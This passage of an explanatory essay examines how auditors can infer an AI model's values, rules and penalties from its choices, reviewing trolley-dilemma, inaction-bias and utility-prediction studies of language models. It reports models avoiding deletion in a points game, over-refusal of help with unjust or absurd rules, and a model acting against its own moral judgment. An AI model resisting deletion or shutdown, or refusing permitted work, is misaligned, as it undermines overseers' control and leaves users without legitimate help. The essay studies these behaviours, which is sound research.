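| One ranking with normally distributed noise | At least one is 50% or lower |
| A mixture of rankings | All may exceed 50%, but they add up to at most 200% |
| A rule that compares options pair by pair | All may be 100% |

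If all three rates were 60% and held up on retesting, they would refute the first account for those options. Rates of 80% would refute the second account as well. If the cycles disappeared when she averaged the rates across the two orders, position would be the most likely cause.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared ways of questioning 24 models and warn that forced choices mix real preferences with effects of the format. Half of the trials could therefore allow the answer "no preference". If the model gave that answer for every pair in a cycle, its forced choices would be poor evidence of what it values.

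The last step is to change the options in a way that should remove the cycle. The threshold assistant's choices cycle because its jobs score 3, 2 and 1 for usefulness, so two of the three gaps don't exceed its 1-point threshold. If the auditor changes the scores to 5, 3 and 1, every gap exceeds the threshold and the assistant should pick the more useful job each time. If she wrote down this prediction beforehand and the cycle disappeared exactly when the gaps passed 1 point, she would have found the rule that produced it. She would have no reason to prefer the rule to a noisier explanation if the cycle came and went regardless of the gaps.

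## Can choices distinguish a rule from a strong preference?

An auditor can recognise the threshold assistant's rule by the cycle it produces, but a duty may produce no inconsistency. The clinic's assistant waits for the nurse instead of opening a private record. It may be following an absolute rule, or it may be weighing privacy against time and treating each unauthorised opening as equal to, say, 1,000 hours of delay. It may also be following a rule that gives way when something serious enough is at stake, such as a life. In ordinary cases, all three would lead to the same choice.

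To distinguish a rule from a strong preference, we need to know whether any amount of saved time would be enough for the assistant to open the record. Finding a ranking of outcomes that fits its choices doesn't settle this, because philosophers can rewrite even an absolute rule as such a ranking.

### What a log of refusals can show

Suppose the log contains only refusals, and the longest delay the assistant accepted was 72 hours. If it never errs, its penalty must be at least 72 hours. A penalty of 73 hours fits the log, but so do a penalty of a million hours and an absolute rule.

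Allowing for random variation doesn't help much. Let K be the penalty and d the delay, both in hours, and count each hour as one unit of utility. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

P(opens the record) = 1 / (1 + e^(K − d))

After 300 refusals at the same delay, the auditor can be 95% confident that the chance of opening is below about 1%, so K must exceed d by at least 4.6 hours. After 3,000 refusals, the chance is below 0.1% and K must exceed d by at least 6.9 hours. Ten times as much data raises the lower bound on K by only 2.3 hours, while a single refusal at a delay 100 hours longer would raise it by about 90 hours.

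If the log contains no openings, a larger penalty K always fits slightly better, so no value of K fits best. Any finite estimate therefore reflects the analyst's starting assumptions or the point at which the program stopped. Constraint-learning algorithms usually compare a constraint with no constraint, so they don't test a large penalty as an alternative.

The auditor would learn more from one deliberate opening than from thousands of refusals, because the opening would refute the absolute rule and put an upper limit on the penalty. If the model samples its answers, she would need to see the opening several times to be sure it wasn't a slip.

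### Tests that separate rules from penalties

The explanations make different predictions in less ordinary situations:

| Situation | Absolute rule | Rule that yields only to serious harm | Penalty of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting would cost 2,000 hours | Refuses | Refuses unless the delay endangers someone | Opens the record |
| A shortcut saves 11 hours but has a 1% chance of exposing a record | Refuses if the rule covers risks | Refuses if the rule covers risks | Takes the shortcut |
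| Opening one record would stop other assistants from opening five | Refuses | Refuses unless the five openings would do serious harm | Opens it if everyone's openings count, refuses if only its own do |
| Opening one record now would prevent five openings of its own later | Disputed | Disputed | Opens the record |
| A record will open by itself unless the assistant spends an hour stopping it | May let it open | May let it open | Stops it if every exposure counts, lets it open if only its own acts do |

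Raising the stakes may not distinguish a threshold from a penalty. If both are 1,000 hours, the two assistants make the same choice when opening one record helps one patient. They can differ when the benefit is spread over many people. If opening a record would save 2,000 patients an hour each, the total time saved exceeds the penalty, so the assistant with the penalty would open it. A rule with an exception only for serious harm would still forbid opening it, because no patient would wait more than an extra hour.

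Adding a small risk can distinguish a rule from a strong preference only if the auditor knows what the rule covers. Many people who would never kill anyone still drive cars, which slightly endangers others. An assistant that takes the shortcut might likewise have an absolute rule against *knowingly* opening a record.

According to Côté (2021), in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, deontologists agree that I may not kill one innocent person to stop you from killing five. They disagree about whether I must violate some rights now if that is the only way to keep myself from violating more later. Côté argues that I must, and that this duty follows from widely accepted requirements of consistent choice.

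The clinic example shows the appeal of such an argument. Suppose that unless the assistant opens one record today, every option it has tomorrow will expose five. If it planned both days in advance and wanted to violate as few rights as possible, it would open the one record. If it applies its rule one day at a time, it refuses today and exposes five records tomorrow, which is the plan it would have rejected at the start. An opponent can reply that today's patient has a claim against the assistant that tomorrow's patients can't cancel. On that view, the assistant was wrong to rank plans by their number of violations.

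An assistant that opens one record today could therefore have either a finite penalty or a duty to minimise its own violations. Its choice rules out only a rule that applies to each act separately.

Treating acting and allowing differently doesn't prove that an agent has constraints either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* mentions that some consequentialists also distinguish positive duties from negative ones. More simply, an assistant that neither opens a record nor stops one from being opened may just prefer to do nothing.

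### The CNI model

Moral psychologists face the same ambiguity in the *trolley problem*. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You can save them by pulling a lever that diverts it towards one person or, in the footbridge version, by pushing a man into its path. Someone who refuses to push may respect a norm against killing, care little about the five, or dislike intervening. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews a model that measures these influences separately, using three parameters between 0 and 1: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

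The method needs four versions of each dilemma. In two versions of one example, a hospital director can stop a virus from spreading by giving an infected student a medicine that will kill her. The virus either is deadly to children and old people or causes only stomach cramps, so acting does more good than harm if the virus is deadly and more harm than good if it is mild. In the other two versions, the student will die unless the director takes her out of quarantine, which may spread the virus. One norm forbids giving her the medicine, and another requires saving her.

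The model treats a choice as a series of steps. With probability C, the person does whatever has the better consequences. Otherwise, with probability N, they do what the norm says. If they do neither, they refrain from acting with probability I and act with probability 1 − I. Liu and Liao (2021), in *CAN Algorithm*, set out the equations that follow. For an action that a norm forbids,

P(act when benefits exceed costs) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

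P(act when costs exceed benefits) = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

If a norm requires the action instead, both probabilities rise by (1 − C)N.

Suppose C is 0.3, N is 0.5 and I is 0.6. The product in both equations is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14. This agent breaks a prohibition 14% of the time when the costs outweigh the benefits, and 30% + 14% = 44% of the time when the benefits are greater. The table compares it with an agent that ignores consequences and norms and does nothing 56% of the time.

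| Dilemma | C = 0.3, N = 0.5, I = 0.6 | C = 0, N = 0, I = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, benefits greater | 44% | 44% |
| Forbidden, costs greater | 14% | 44% |
| Required, benefits greater | 79% | 44% |
| Required, costs greater | 49% | 44% |

The usual trolley problem covers only the top row, where the agents look identical.

An analyst can calculate C, N and I from the four percentages, but the answer depends on the assumption that consequences come first. Liu and Liao object that people probably consider consequences and norms at the same time. If we put the norm first, the same percentages give C = 0.46 and N = 0.35, so an agent that seemed to care more about norms now seems to care more about consequences. Liu and Liao's method averages the differences between versions instead of using sequential steps, which gives 0.30 for consequences and 0.35 for norms. Gawronski and Ng accept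 that the order is arbitrary and that every order fits equally well, but add that all the original findings held up when researchers swapped C and N. The model is therefore safer for comparing agents than for judging what matters most to one of them.

If an agent always follows the norm, its choices contain no information about C or I, so the usual fitting method can't estimate them. This could easily happen with a language model that always gives its most likely answer. A high N also doesn't show that a rule is absolute, because the benefits have only two levels.

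### How language models answer moral dilemmas

In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 27 trolley scenarios to 14 models from six providers. They posed each scenario under ten ethical framings, such as deontology and family loyalty, and collected 3,780 forced decisions. In their table of choices, every model diverts the trolley from five people towards one, and also from five towards four. Every model would also sacrifice itself to save five people, while only 38% of people in a large online poll chose to sacrifice themselves.

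So a net gain of one life was enough to make these models pull the lever. But many people who would pull it think it wrong to push the man off the bridge, so the lever is a weak test of a rule against killing. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models treated the lever and the footbridge differently. Several models at first declined to endorse any action in the study's dilemmas, and the researchers had to press them for a choice. A record of only the final answers would have left out this initial reluctance.

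The reasons that models give also vary with the number of people on each side. In more than 600 trolley scenarios, *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found more deontological reasoning when the two sides were balanced and more consequentialist reasoning when they weren't. When both tracks hold the same number of people, counting lives can't settle the choice, so even a thorough consequentialist would have to mention something else. The pattern therefore doesn't necessarily show that the models follow duties that give way when the stakes are high.

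Some experiments keep the dilemma the same and change what the prompt says about consequences. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started with 302 dilemmas, such as whether to kill a gang's leader to save hostages. They then wrote versions that spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family. They tested 22 models and collected 60 answers per scenario, spread over three question formats and both orders of the options.

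Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Models that rarely broke rules shifted about as much as those that often broke them, although newer closed models shifted less. A survey of 132 people found similar shifts of 8 points for stated benefits, 11 for vivid suffering and 12 for family.

These results count against an absolute rule that covers all the dilemmas, but they don't fit a fixed penalty well either. Sauter and Schirmer changed how they described the stakes and tried to keep the outcomes the same, so an agent that had already taken the benefits into account should have given the same answer. The models either hadn't thought of the benefits or gave them more weight once the prompt mentioned them. The shift is also an average, so the models may still follow some particular rules without exception. In a smaller comparison in *Moral Safety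 in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026), models made the same decision with and without stated consequences in 73% to 97% of cases, depending on the model.

Discussion can change moral judgments too. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to violate a norm for the greater good. Each model answered alone and after six rounds of discussion among two or three copies of itself. Discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.4 overall and by about 1.8 in personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to save five. It made no significant difference in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch. GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three.

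The reason for this shift is unclear. In their summary, Keshmirian and colleagues attribute it to weaker sensitivity to norms or greater impartiality. But when they used the CNI dilemmas and pooled the models, ratings increased significantly only where acting both served the greater good and respected the norm. They compared ratings for each type of dilemma but didn't report values of C, N and I, which might have distinguished between the two explanations. Whatever the cause, a rule or penalty inferred from a model working alone may not describe the same model in a team.

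The language of the test also matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open-weight models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. On dilemmas that native speakers had judged in each language, the models' agreement with those speakers ranged from 0.75 in English to 0.32 in Hindi, where 1 is perfect. A second model then classified the explanations that Qwen 3.5 27B gave for its judgments. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common kind in five languages, but deontological reasoning was in Hindi, so an auditor could reach opposite conclusions about Qwen by testing it in different languages. However, the classification covers only one model's stated reasons, which may not have caused its answers.

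Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that the models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Sauter and Schirmer guard against this by averaging over formats and orders.

### Inaction bias

A model that won't push the man may just favour doing nothing. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports a stronger preference for inaction in language models than in people. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes a comparison with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas and a second study with 490 participants. In the second study, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", even when rewording the question changed which action "no" meant.

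Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tried to separate a preference for inaction from a preference about outcomes. They wrote two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In the first version of one dilemma, a friend will put down a badly injured deer if you tell him to. In the second, he is about to do it unless you stop him. A model that prefers to end the deer's suffering should answer "yes" in the first version and "no" in the second. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second.

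Eight models chose inaction in both versions of a dilemma between 6.3% and 55.0% of the time. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% with 8 billion parameters and 11% with 70 billion. The average across models was about 30% on the dilemmas tested, which Lee and colleagues had selected because moral theories disagreed on them, and about 17% on a random sample from their full set. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of double inaction, but it chose to *act* in both versions 23% of the time, so it wasn't especially consistent. Asking models to state a moral principle before answering reduced double inaction on average, which suggests that they sometimes defaulted to inaction hastily.

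This design has two weaknesses for an auditor looking for duties. "No" means inaction in both versions, so a habit of saying "no" would look like a preference for inaction. More importantly, someone with a rule against having animals killed, but no duty to stop other people from killing them, would also answer "no" twice. Lee and colleagues count this pattern as a bias, but it is inconsistent only for an agent that judges choices by their outcomes.

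Norms that require action can help distinguish a sense of duty from a preference for inaction. Suppose the clinic's assistant has promised to phone a patient before noon. A sense of duty would lead it to phone, while a preference for inaction would lead it to break the promise. The CNI model includes such dilemmas for the same reason.

### Trained refusal

Safety training could also explain choices that look deontological, because a model may refuse anything that resembles the requests it learned to refuse. *CORDA* (2026) argues that this may be why some models avoid harming someone directly even when instructed to minimise total harm. Some models changed their answers when given an explicit order of priorities, but others didn't, even when they could state the priority correctly.

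Models can also refuse to help break a rule whether or not it deserves respect. *Blind Refusal* (2026) asked models from seven families to help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models declined in 75% of cases, including cases where they had discussed what was wrong with the rule. Either a duty to respect every rule or a habit of refusing whenever someone mentions breaking one could explain this, but a duty to respect only legitimate rules can't.

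*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared what small open models judged right with what they did. It asked a model which option a person in a story should choose, then separately put the model in that person's place. In one scenario, a hospital administrator can save her job by misreporting waiting times. OLMo-3-7B took the option it had judged wrong in about a fifth of the scenarios that passed the study's screening. Meta's version of Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar gap between judgment and action, but Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same base weights, showed none that the study could detect. Later training can therefore determine whether a model acts on its own moral judgments.

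Reasoning about the stakes before acting made OLMo-3 and Llama act more in line with their judgments. Reblitz-Richardson then wrote 264 scenarios in which obeying a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present. If the models had been weighing harm, reasoning should have moved them away from the rule. Reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B towards the rule, with no detectable weakening of the effect, while the effect in Llama shrank to about a seventh of its earlier size. OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B seem to respond more to the written rule itself than to the harm it usually prevents. But they could have either an absolute rule of obedience or a strong preference for obeying.

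Evidence from inside models suggests that refusal doesn't always have the same source. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that refusals depended on signs of harm in two of four models and on broader moral content in a third. The result for the fourth was unclear.

### Measuring a penalty with small risks

To test for a penalty of 1,000 hours directly, the auditor would need a delay of about six weeks. A model might not believe the scenario, or might refuse for some other reason. She could offer small risks instead. Suppose a faster booking tool occasionally exposes a private record. An assistant that weighs privacy against time should use the tool whenever the hours saved exceed 1,000 times the chance of exposure:

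| Chance of exposure | Penalty of 1,000 hours | Rule against any risk | Rule that ignores risks below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Uses the tool to save more than 100 hours | Never uses it | Never uses it |
| 1% | Uses it to save more than 10 hours | Never uses it | Uses it to save any time |
| 0.1% | Uses it to save more than 1 hour | Never uses it | Uses it to save any time |

If the time saving the assistant requires falls in proportion to the risk of opening a record, the auditor can estimate the penalty from choices involving ordinary delays. The decisive test would then be a case where opening a record outright saves somewhat more time than the estimate, perhaps 1,200 hours. If the assistant applies a single finite penalty, it will open the record. If it refuses, it has a rule against knowingly opening records, or at least treats a certain violation very differently from a risky one.

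She would need controls, including the usual check that the assistant uses the faster tool freely when patients have given permission. She should include promises that require it to act, and word the questions so that "yes" means acting in only half of them. She should also repeat the tests without any written privacy rule in the prompt, and record refusals to answer separately from choices. Reasoning models tend to calculate expected values when a question looks like a gamble, so showing them the tool's error log would be better than stating a probability.

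If the assistant rejects every risk she offers, she still can't conclude that its rule is absolute. Refusing a 0.1% risk to save 10 hours implies a penalty of at least 10,000 hours, and refusing the same risk to save 20 hours implies at least 20,000. Each further refusal raises the bound, but the bound stays finite.

Perfect obedience also would not show that the assistant consults a rule. Gawronski and Ng distinguish *rule-conforming* judgments, which merely agree with a rule, from *rule-following* ones, which come from considering it, and say that the CNI model measures only conformity. If one assistant checks whether the patient has given permission and applies a rule, while another has learned an aversion that arises in exactly the same situations, no choice in those situations could distinguish them.

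## Do inferred values predict what an AI does elsewhere?

An auditor cares whether an assistant checks for permission or has merely learned an aversion because the two kinds of assistant might act differently in situations she hasn't observed. Every representation of values matters for the same reason. A utility function, a mixture of rankings, a constraint or a list of reasons can fit a questionnaire perfectly and still be useless for predicting conduct, because judging an outcome and acting to bring it about are different tasks. For example, a person may sincerely rank charities by merit and never give to any of them.

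### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Olli Järviniemi objected that GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives were poor evidence of what the model would do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether such utilities affect behaviour in seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5.

They first repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. They fitted a Thurstone model to each AI model's choices in each domain, holding back 5% of the pairs. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case. Some rankings were as troubling as the earlier ones. For example, the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people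 from western Europe.

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether models would write better when an outcome they preferred depended on the quality of their work. Each model wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt said that the piece was a competition entry and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. The model wrote two entries for the same task, one for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged 8,400 such pairs without knowing which outcome went with which entry.

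Entries for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of untied pairs (95% confidence interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The result was similar when the models could reason before writing essays. Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably produce larger differences in quality.

The models might have been unable to vary their quality, or the judges unable to notice. Three further comparisons, with the same tasks and judges, count against both explanations:

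| First entry | Second entry | How often the first won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome at stake | Dispreferred outcome at stake | 51.2% |
| Prompt urges maximum effort | No such urging | 76.8% |
| Prompt calls the model "world-class" | Prompt calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome at stake | No outcome at stake | 40.5% |

The comparison with harmful outcomes, such as funding for biological weapons, is the most informative because the models were responding to an outcome rather than an instruction. But Zhou and Ackerman deliberately chose outcomes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, so the worse entries may be a mild form of refusal.

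Preferences may still have small effects, since more than half of the main comparisons ended in a tie. One reader of the study thought the models could tell that the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful outcomes had changed the models' writing in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' reasoning rarely showed suspicion. Another reader suggested more natural stakes, such as a student needing to pass a class to begin a career saving giant pandas. Ackerman agreed that realism was hard to achieve without hinting at what the researchers wanted.

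A third reader asked if training had already pushed quality to its maximum, or had broken the link between a model's preferences and its effort. The first suggestion doesn't fit the data, because a prompt urging effort produced easily better entries than an ordinary prompt, while entries for preferred outcomes were no better than the ordinary ones. The second is harder to dismiss, because developers reward models for doing every task well, whoever benefits. A surgeon may like some patients more than others and still operate on all of them with equal care, and a model that follows a similar norm would produce this result. Its preferences could still matter when it had to choose between people, as when allocating hospital beds.

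Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences aren't necessarily a safety concern. Their experiment supports this for how much effort models put into writing, but it didn't test decisions about who gets what. They cite Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks.

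### Trade-offs that affect the model itself

A model might care more about outcomes that affect it directly. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested this with a game in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points. The prompt tells the model to maximise its points. In five versions of the game, the prompt adds that picking 3 will also bring a penalty, with a severity from 0 to 10: less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth version, picking 2 instead earns the model free time.

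The researchers ran each version 50 times at each level on eight models, which gave 48 combinations of model and category. In 23 of them, the level had a statistically significant effect on how often the model picked 3. The researchers judged only five of the 48 to be coherent, meaning that the effect was substantial and the model's choices either changed gradually or switched cleanly once. They classed 17 as weak and found no trade-off in the other 26.

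The count of five is probably too low, because a single reversal between neighbouring levels could disqualify a combination, and chance produces many reversals. If a model's true rate of picking 3 is 90% at two neighbouring levels, the observed rate will rise from the first to the second about 43% of the time with 50 samples at each. GPT-4o's rate varied by 90 percentage points as the capability restrictions became more severe, yet this counted as weak because the change wasn't steady. The 26 cases without a trade-off are also ambiguous, because a model that always picked 3 was following its instructions.

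For an auditor, the differences between penalties matter more than the totals. Claude Opus 4.1 avoided deletion at every level above 0, but shutdown made no difference to its choices at any level. An auditor who had tested only deletion might have inferred a general desire to keep running and wrongly predicted that the model would avoid shutdown too. Shutdown can be temporary, so the two responses may be consistent, but the auditor couldn't have predicted one from the other without knowing why the model avoided deletion.

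One possible reason is that a deleted model can't earn more points. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that this was the final round, which should have removed any concern about future points. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded much as before. Among the other models, some aversions weakened and some grew stronger, so concern about future points can't explain the results in general.

### The same situation in different formats

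Predicting behaviour should be easier if the situation stays the same and only the answer format changes. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 5,144 situations to 35 configurations of open-weight models. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs shown in both orders, and wrote their own. The researchers then described each set of answers as a profile of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, benevolence and power.

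Only 17 configurations produced enough valid answers to compare ratings with choices. All 17 tended to choose the response they had rated higher, and in ten the result passed every statistical check. The median configuration chose the higher-rated response about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The value profiles matched less well once the models wrote freely:

| Formats compared | Median rank correlation of the ten values |
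|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free text | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free text | 0.43 |

A standard 40-item questionnaire about values did worst; its correlation with free text was only 0.04. The methods can also give different profiles for the same model. GLM-4.7's top values were stimulation and benevolence in its ratings, self-direction and benevolence in its choices, and security and achievement in its own writing.

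Some of this drop may come from how the values were measured. Ratings and choices concerned the same prepared responses, so any error in labelling the values in a response affected both profiles alike. Free text had to be labelled separately, and the main labelling method found no values in almost half of it. Other methods found values in nearly every text but often identified different ones. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about whether ratings and free text express the same values.

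The result was much clearer in a later test that needed no labels, where the researchers offered each model a choice between its own answer and the prepared ones. All 17 configurations with sufficient data strongly preferred their own. So what a model writes predicts what it will choose, even if its value profile doesn't carry over. This preference could be for its own style as much as for the values expressed.

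Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared models' short and long answers. They gave five families of small models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two actions linked to different sets of values. One dilemma is whether someone should disclose her health status, which sets honesty and courage against privacy and independence. They scored 301 values from the short answers, using an algorithm designed to rate players in team games. For the long answers, they asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the most important values, and scored each value by how early it appeared.

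The two sets of scores correlated only weakly, and training the models as assistants raised the correlation only a little. Rankings differed even between long answers of different lengths, although those from answers with 10 and 20 arguments were fairly similar. The change in format may not be the only cause of these differences, because OLMo's rankings were inconsistent even when it answered the same long question repeatedly. The method also assumes that the models put their most important arguments first, as instructed. If a model put its most important argument last, the method would rank the value behind that argument lowest.

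### From ranked values to new questions

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a researcher named Tim tested whether value rankings predict answers to new questions. He used 43,960 questions that other researchers had written, each giving a model a chance to express two different values. An automatic grader had scored how strongly each reply expressed them. Tim fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these scores, with 3,302 values as the options and an extra term for questions worded to favour one of the two values.

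On questions not used to fit them, the rankings correctly predicted the winning value 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For o4-mini they were right 62.4% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. These predictions are harder than those in *Utility Engineering*, because the models were answering users rather than being asked to state a preference. The grader's judgments may also add error.

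Tim then tried four of the models in longer conversations, where an automated auditor drew out how each model balanced the values in 20 pairs. The rankings predicted the results better than chance, especially where they implied a strong preference. For example, Grok-4's scores for "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" differ by 7.1, which implies that dramatic craft wins 99.9% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini's differ by 1.7, which implies about 85%, and the predictions for this model were less reliable. But 20 pairs is a small sample. Tim had also looked for pairs with large differences, which made the test easier than one using random pairs.

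The rankings didn't predict refusals. Tim took requests that models sometimes refuse and reworded them to mention values the model ranked highly, which generally had no effect. He suggests that training can instil something like hard rules that override other values, but the rewording may have been too superficial to show this. For example, Grok-4 ranked "academic excellence" highly, so he had a user who wanted sexist remarks about drivers mention doing well in a calculus exam. Answering that request wouldn't promote academic excellence, so even a purely consequentialist model would have had no reason to change its answer.

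### Costs inferred together with beliefs

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had more success, partly because they asked the models what they believed as well as what they would do. A doctor who sends a patient home may care little about missing an illness, or may be almost sure that the patient is healthy. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness costs c, and the chance of illness is p. Sending the patient home is then the better choice if

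c < (1 − p) / p

The doctor's choice is compatible with any c below 99 if she thinks p is 1%, but only with c below 1.5 if she thinks p is 40%. The values we can infer from her decision therefore depend heavily on her estimate of p.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on cases involving heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and crying infants. The models estimated the probability of illness and separately chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The researchers then fitted a random utility model to find how heavily the models weighed false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals against one another.

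Combined with the stated probabilities, these costs matched 61% to 82% of the models' decisions. The costs the models reported when asked directly matched only 24% to 60%, so an auditor would have learned more from their choices than from their self-reports. But neither figure shows how well the costs predict new behaviour. The researchers had fitted the inferred costs to the same decisions, and in some settings the models deferred so often that "always defer" would have matched most decisions too.

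In the next test, the researchers told each model which costs to use and predicted how much its decisions would improve if it adopted them and kept its beliefs. The correlation between the predicted and actual improvements was 0.56. It rose to 0.91 when the researchers used costs refitted to the new decisions, because the models had only partly adopted the costs they were given. The higher correlation supports the division into beliefs and costs, but an auditor can't refit costs to decisions that an AI hasn't made yet.

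Giving the models accurate probabilities changed the costs implied by their decisions. They deferred less often, as though deferral now had a higher cost. If the costs were stable, only the models' beliefs should have changed. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of −0.26. An auditor who inferred the costs from prompts without a probability would therefore have mispredicted decisions in the same clinic once someone added a probability to the prompts.

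### Sharing money

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, examined a range of mostly small open-weight models. In one task, a version of the *dictator game*, the model offers another player a share of a pot of money. If the other player refuses, the model keeps everything, so a purely selfish model should offer nothing.

Most of the models offered close to half. To describe these choices, the researchers used a utility function with an aversion to inequality:

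U = (1 − p) − α max(1 − 2p, 0) − β max(2p − 1, 0)

Here p is the share the model gives away, α measures its dislike of having more than the other player, and β measures its dislike of having less. Keeping the whole pot is worth 1 − α and an even split is worth 0.5, so a model with α above 0.5 prefers the even split. Of the nine models that could be fitted, eight had an α between about 1.5 and 3.7. An earlier analysis of human experiments estimated α at about 0.4.

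The size of the pot made almost no difference to the share that models offered, but the description of the game mattered much more. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving away about 1% when prompted to advise the player who makes the offer, but offered about 44% when it had to play that role itself in a version written in the third person. Offers also fell towards zero when Cook and colleagues disguised the game as a currency trade with the same payoffs for the model.

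Someone who cares about fairness could reasonably make all of these choices, so they don't necessarily show that the models' fairness is superficial. An adviser has a duty to the client, and a discount for an institutional buyer isn't much like sharing money with another player. The fitted utility function can't predict these choices because it includes only the shares of the money, not the role or relationship that might justify them.

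In a second task, the models decided whether to accept a permanent job or stay unemployed and wait for a better offer. The lowest wage that a model accepts implies a discount factor, which measures its patience. For nearly all the models, this factor had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 across different wages, benefits and risks, even when the task description stayed the same. That is large compared with the averages, which ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8, so a model's patience in one job market was a poor guide to its patience in another.

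### What counts as a prediction

These studies differ greatly in how far the predicted behaviour is from the behaviour used to infer the values:

| Study | Evidence used | What it should predict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Ackerman | Forced choices | Other forced choices in the same domain | 94.4% correct |
| Cook and colleagues | Offers in a game | Offers with a different pot | Almost no change |
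| Tim | Replies to some questions | Replies to other questions | 62% to 88% correct |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | Ratings of responses | Choices between those responses | About 73% agreement |
| Nair and Wang | Short decisions | Order of arguments in long answers | Weak correlation |
| Yamin and colleagues | Medical decisions | Benefit of telling a model which costs to use | Correlation of 0.56 |
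| Cook and colleagues | Offers in a game | Offers in the game reworded as a trade | Large shift towards zero |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Forced choices | Quality of writing | No detectable effect |

Mikaelson and colleagues looked for a regular response to each penalty and didn't use one response to predict another, so their study doesn't fit neatly into this table.

The percentages and correlations aren't directly comparable, but the results are weakest when the model had to do a different kind of task or play a different role. A high score on held-out questions from the same questionnaire therefore doesn't guarantee accurate predictions elsewhere. The failures also have different causes. A fairness function that omits the player's role needs a feature for it, while utilities that don't affect the model's effort may still predict its choices between outcomes well.

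### A test in long tasks

All of these tests ended within a single reply or conversation. AI agents now work on tasks that last for hours, and they make many choices along the way that nobody presents to them as choices. The most useful experiment would infer a model's values in one setting and use them to predict what it does in such a task.

Suppose the auditor asks the clinic's assistant a series of short questions about privacy and delay, then has it manage a simulated clinic's bookings for a week. Before the week begins, she writes down the predictions of three models fitted to the same answers:

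- *One utility function*: opening a private record without permission is as bad as 20 hours of delay, so the assistant will open it whenever waiting would take longer.
- *A rule*: the assistant will open it only to prevent serious harm to a patient.
- *A context-dependent utility*: the penalty is normally 20 hours, but rises to 100 after someone mentions privacy.

The rule and both utility models could fit the short answers about equally well if the long delays in the questions were usually dangerous and few questions mentioned privacy. The simulated week should therefore include cases where their predictions differ. If waiting would take 50 hours and harm nobody, the rule predicts that the assistant will wait, while both utility models predict that it will open the record. But if another patient has complained about privacy that morning, the context-dependent model also predicts that it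 will wait.

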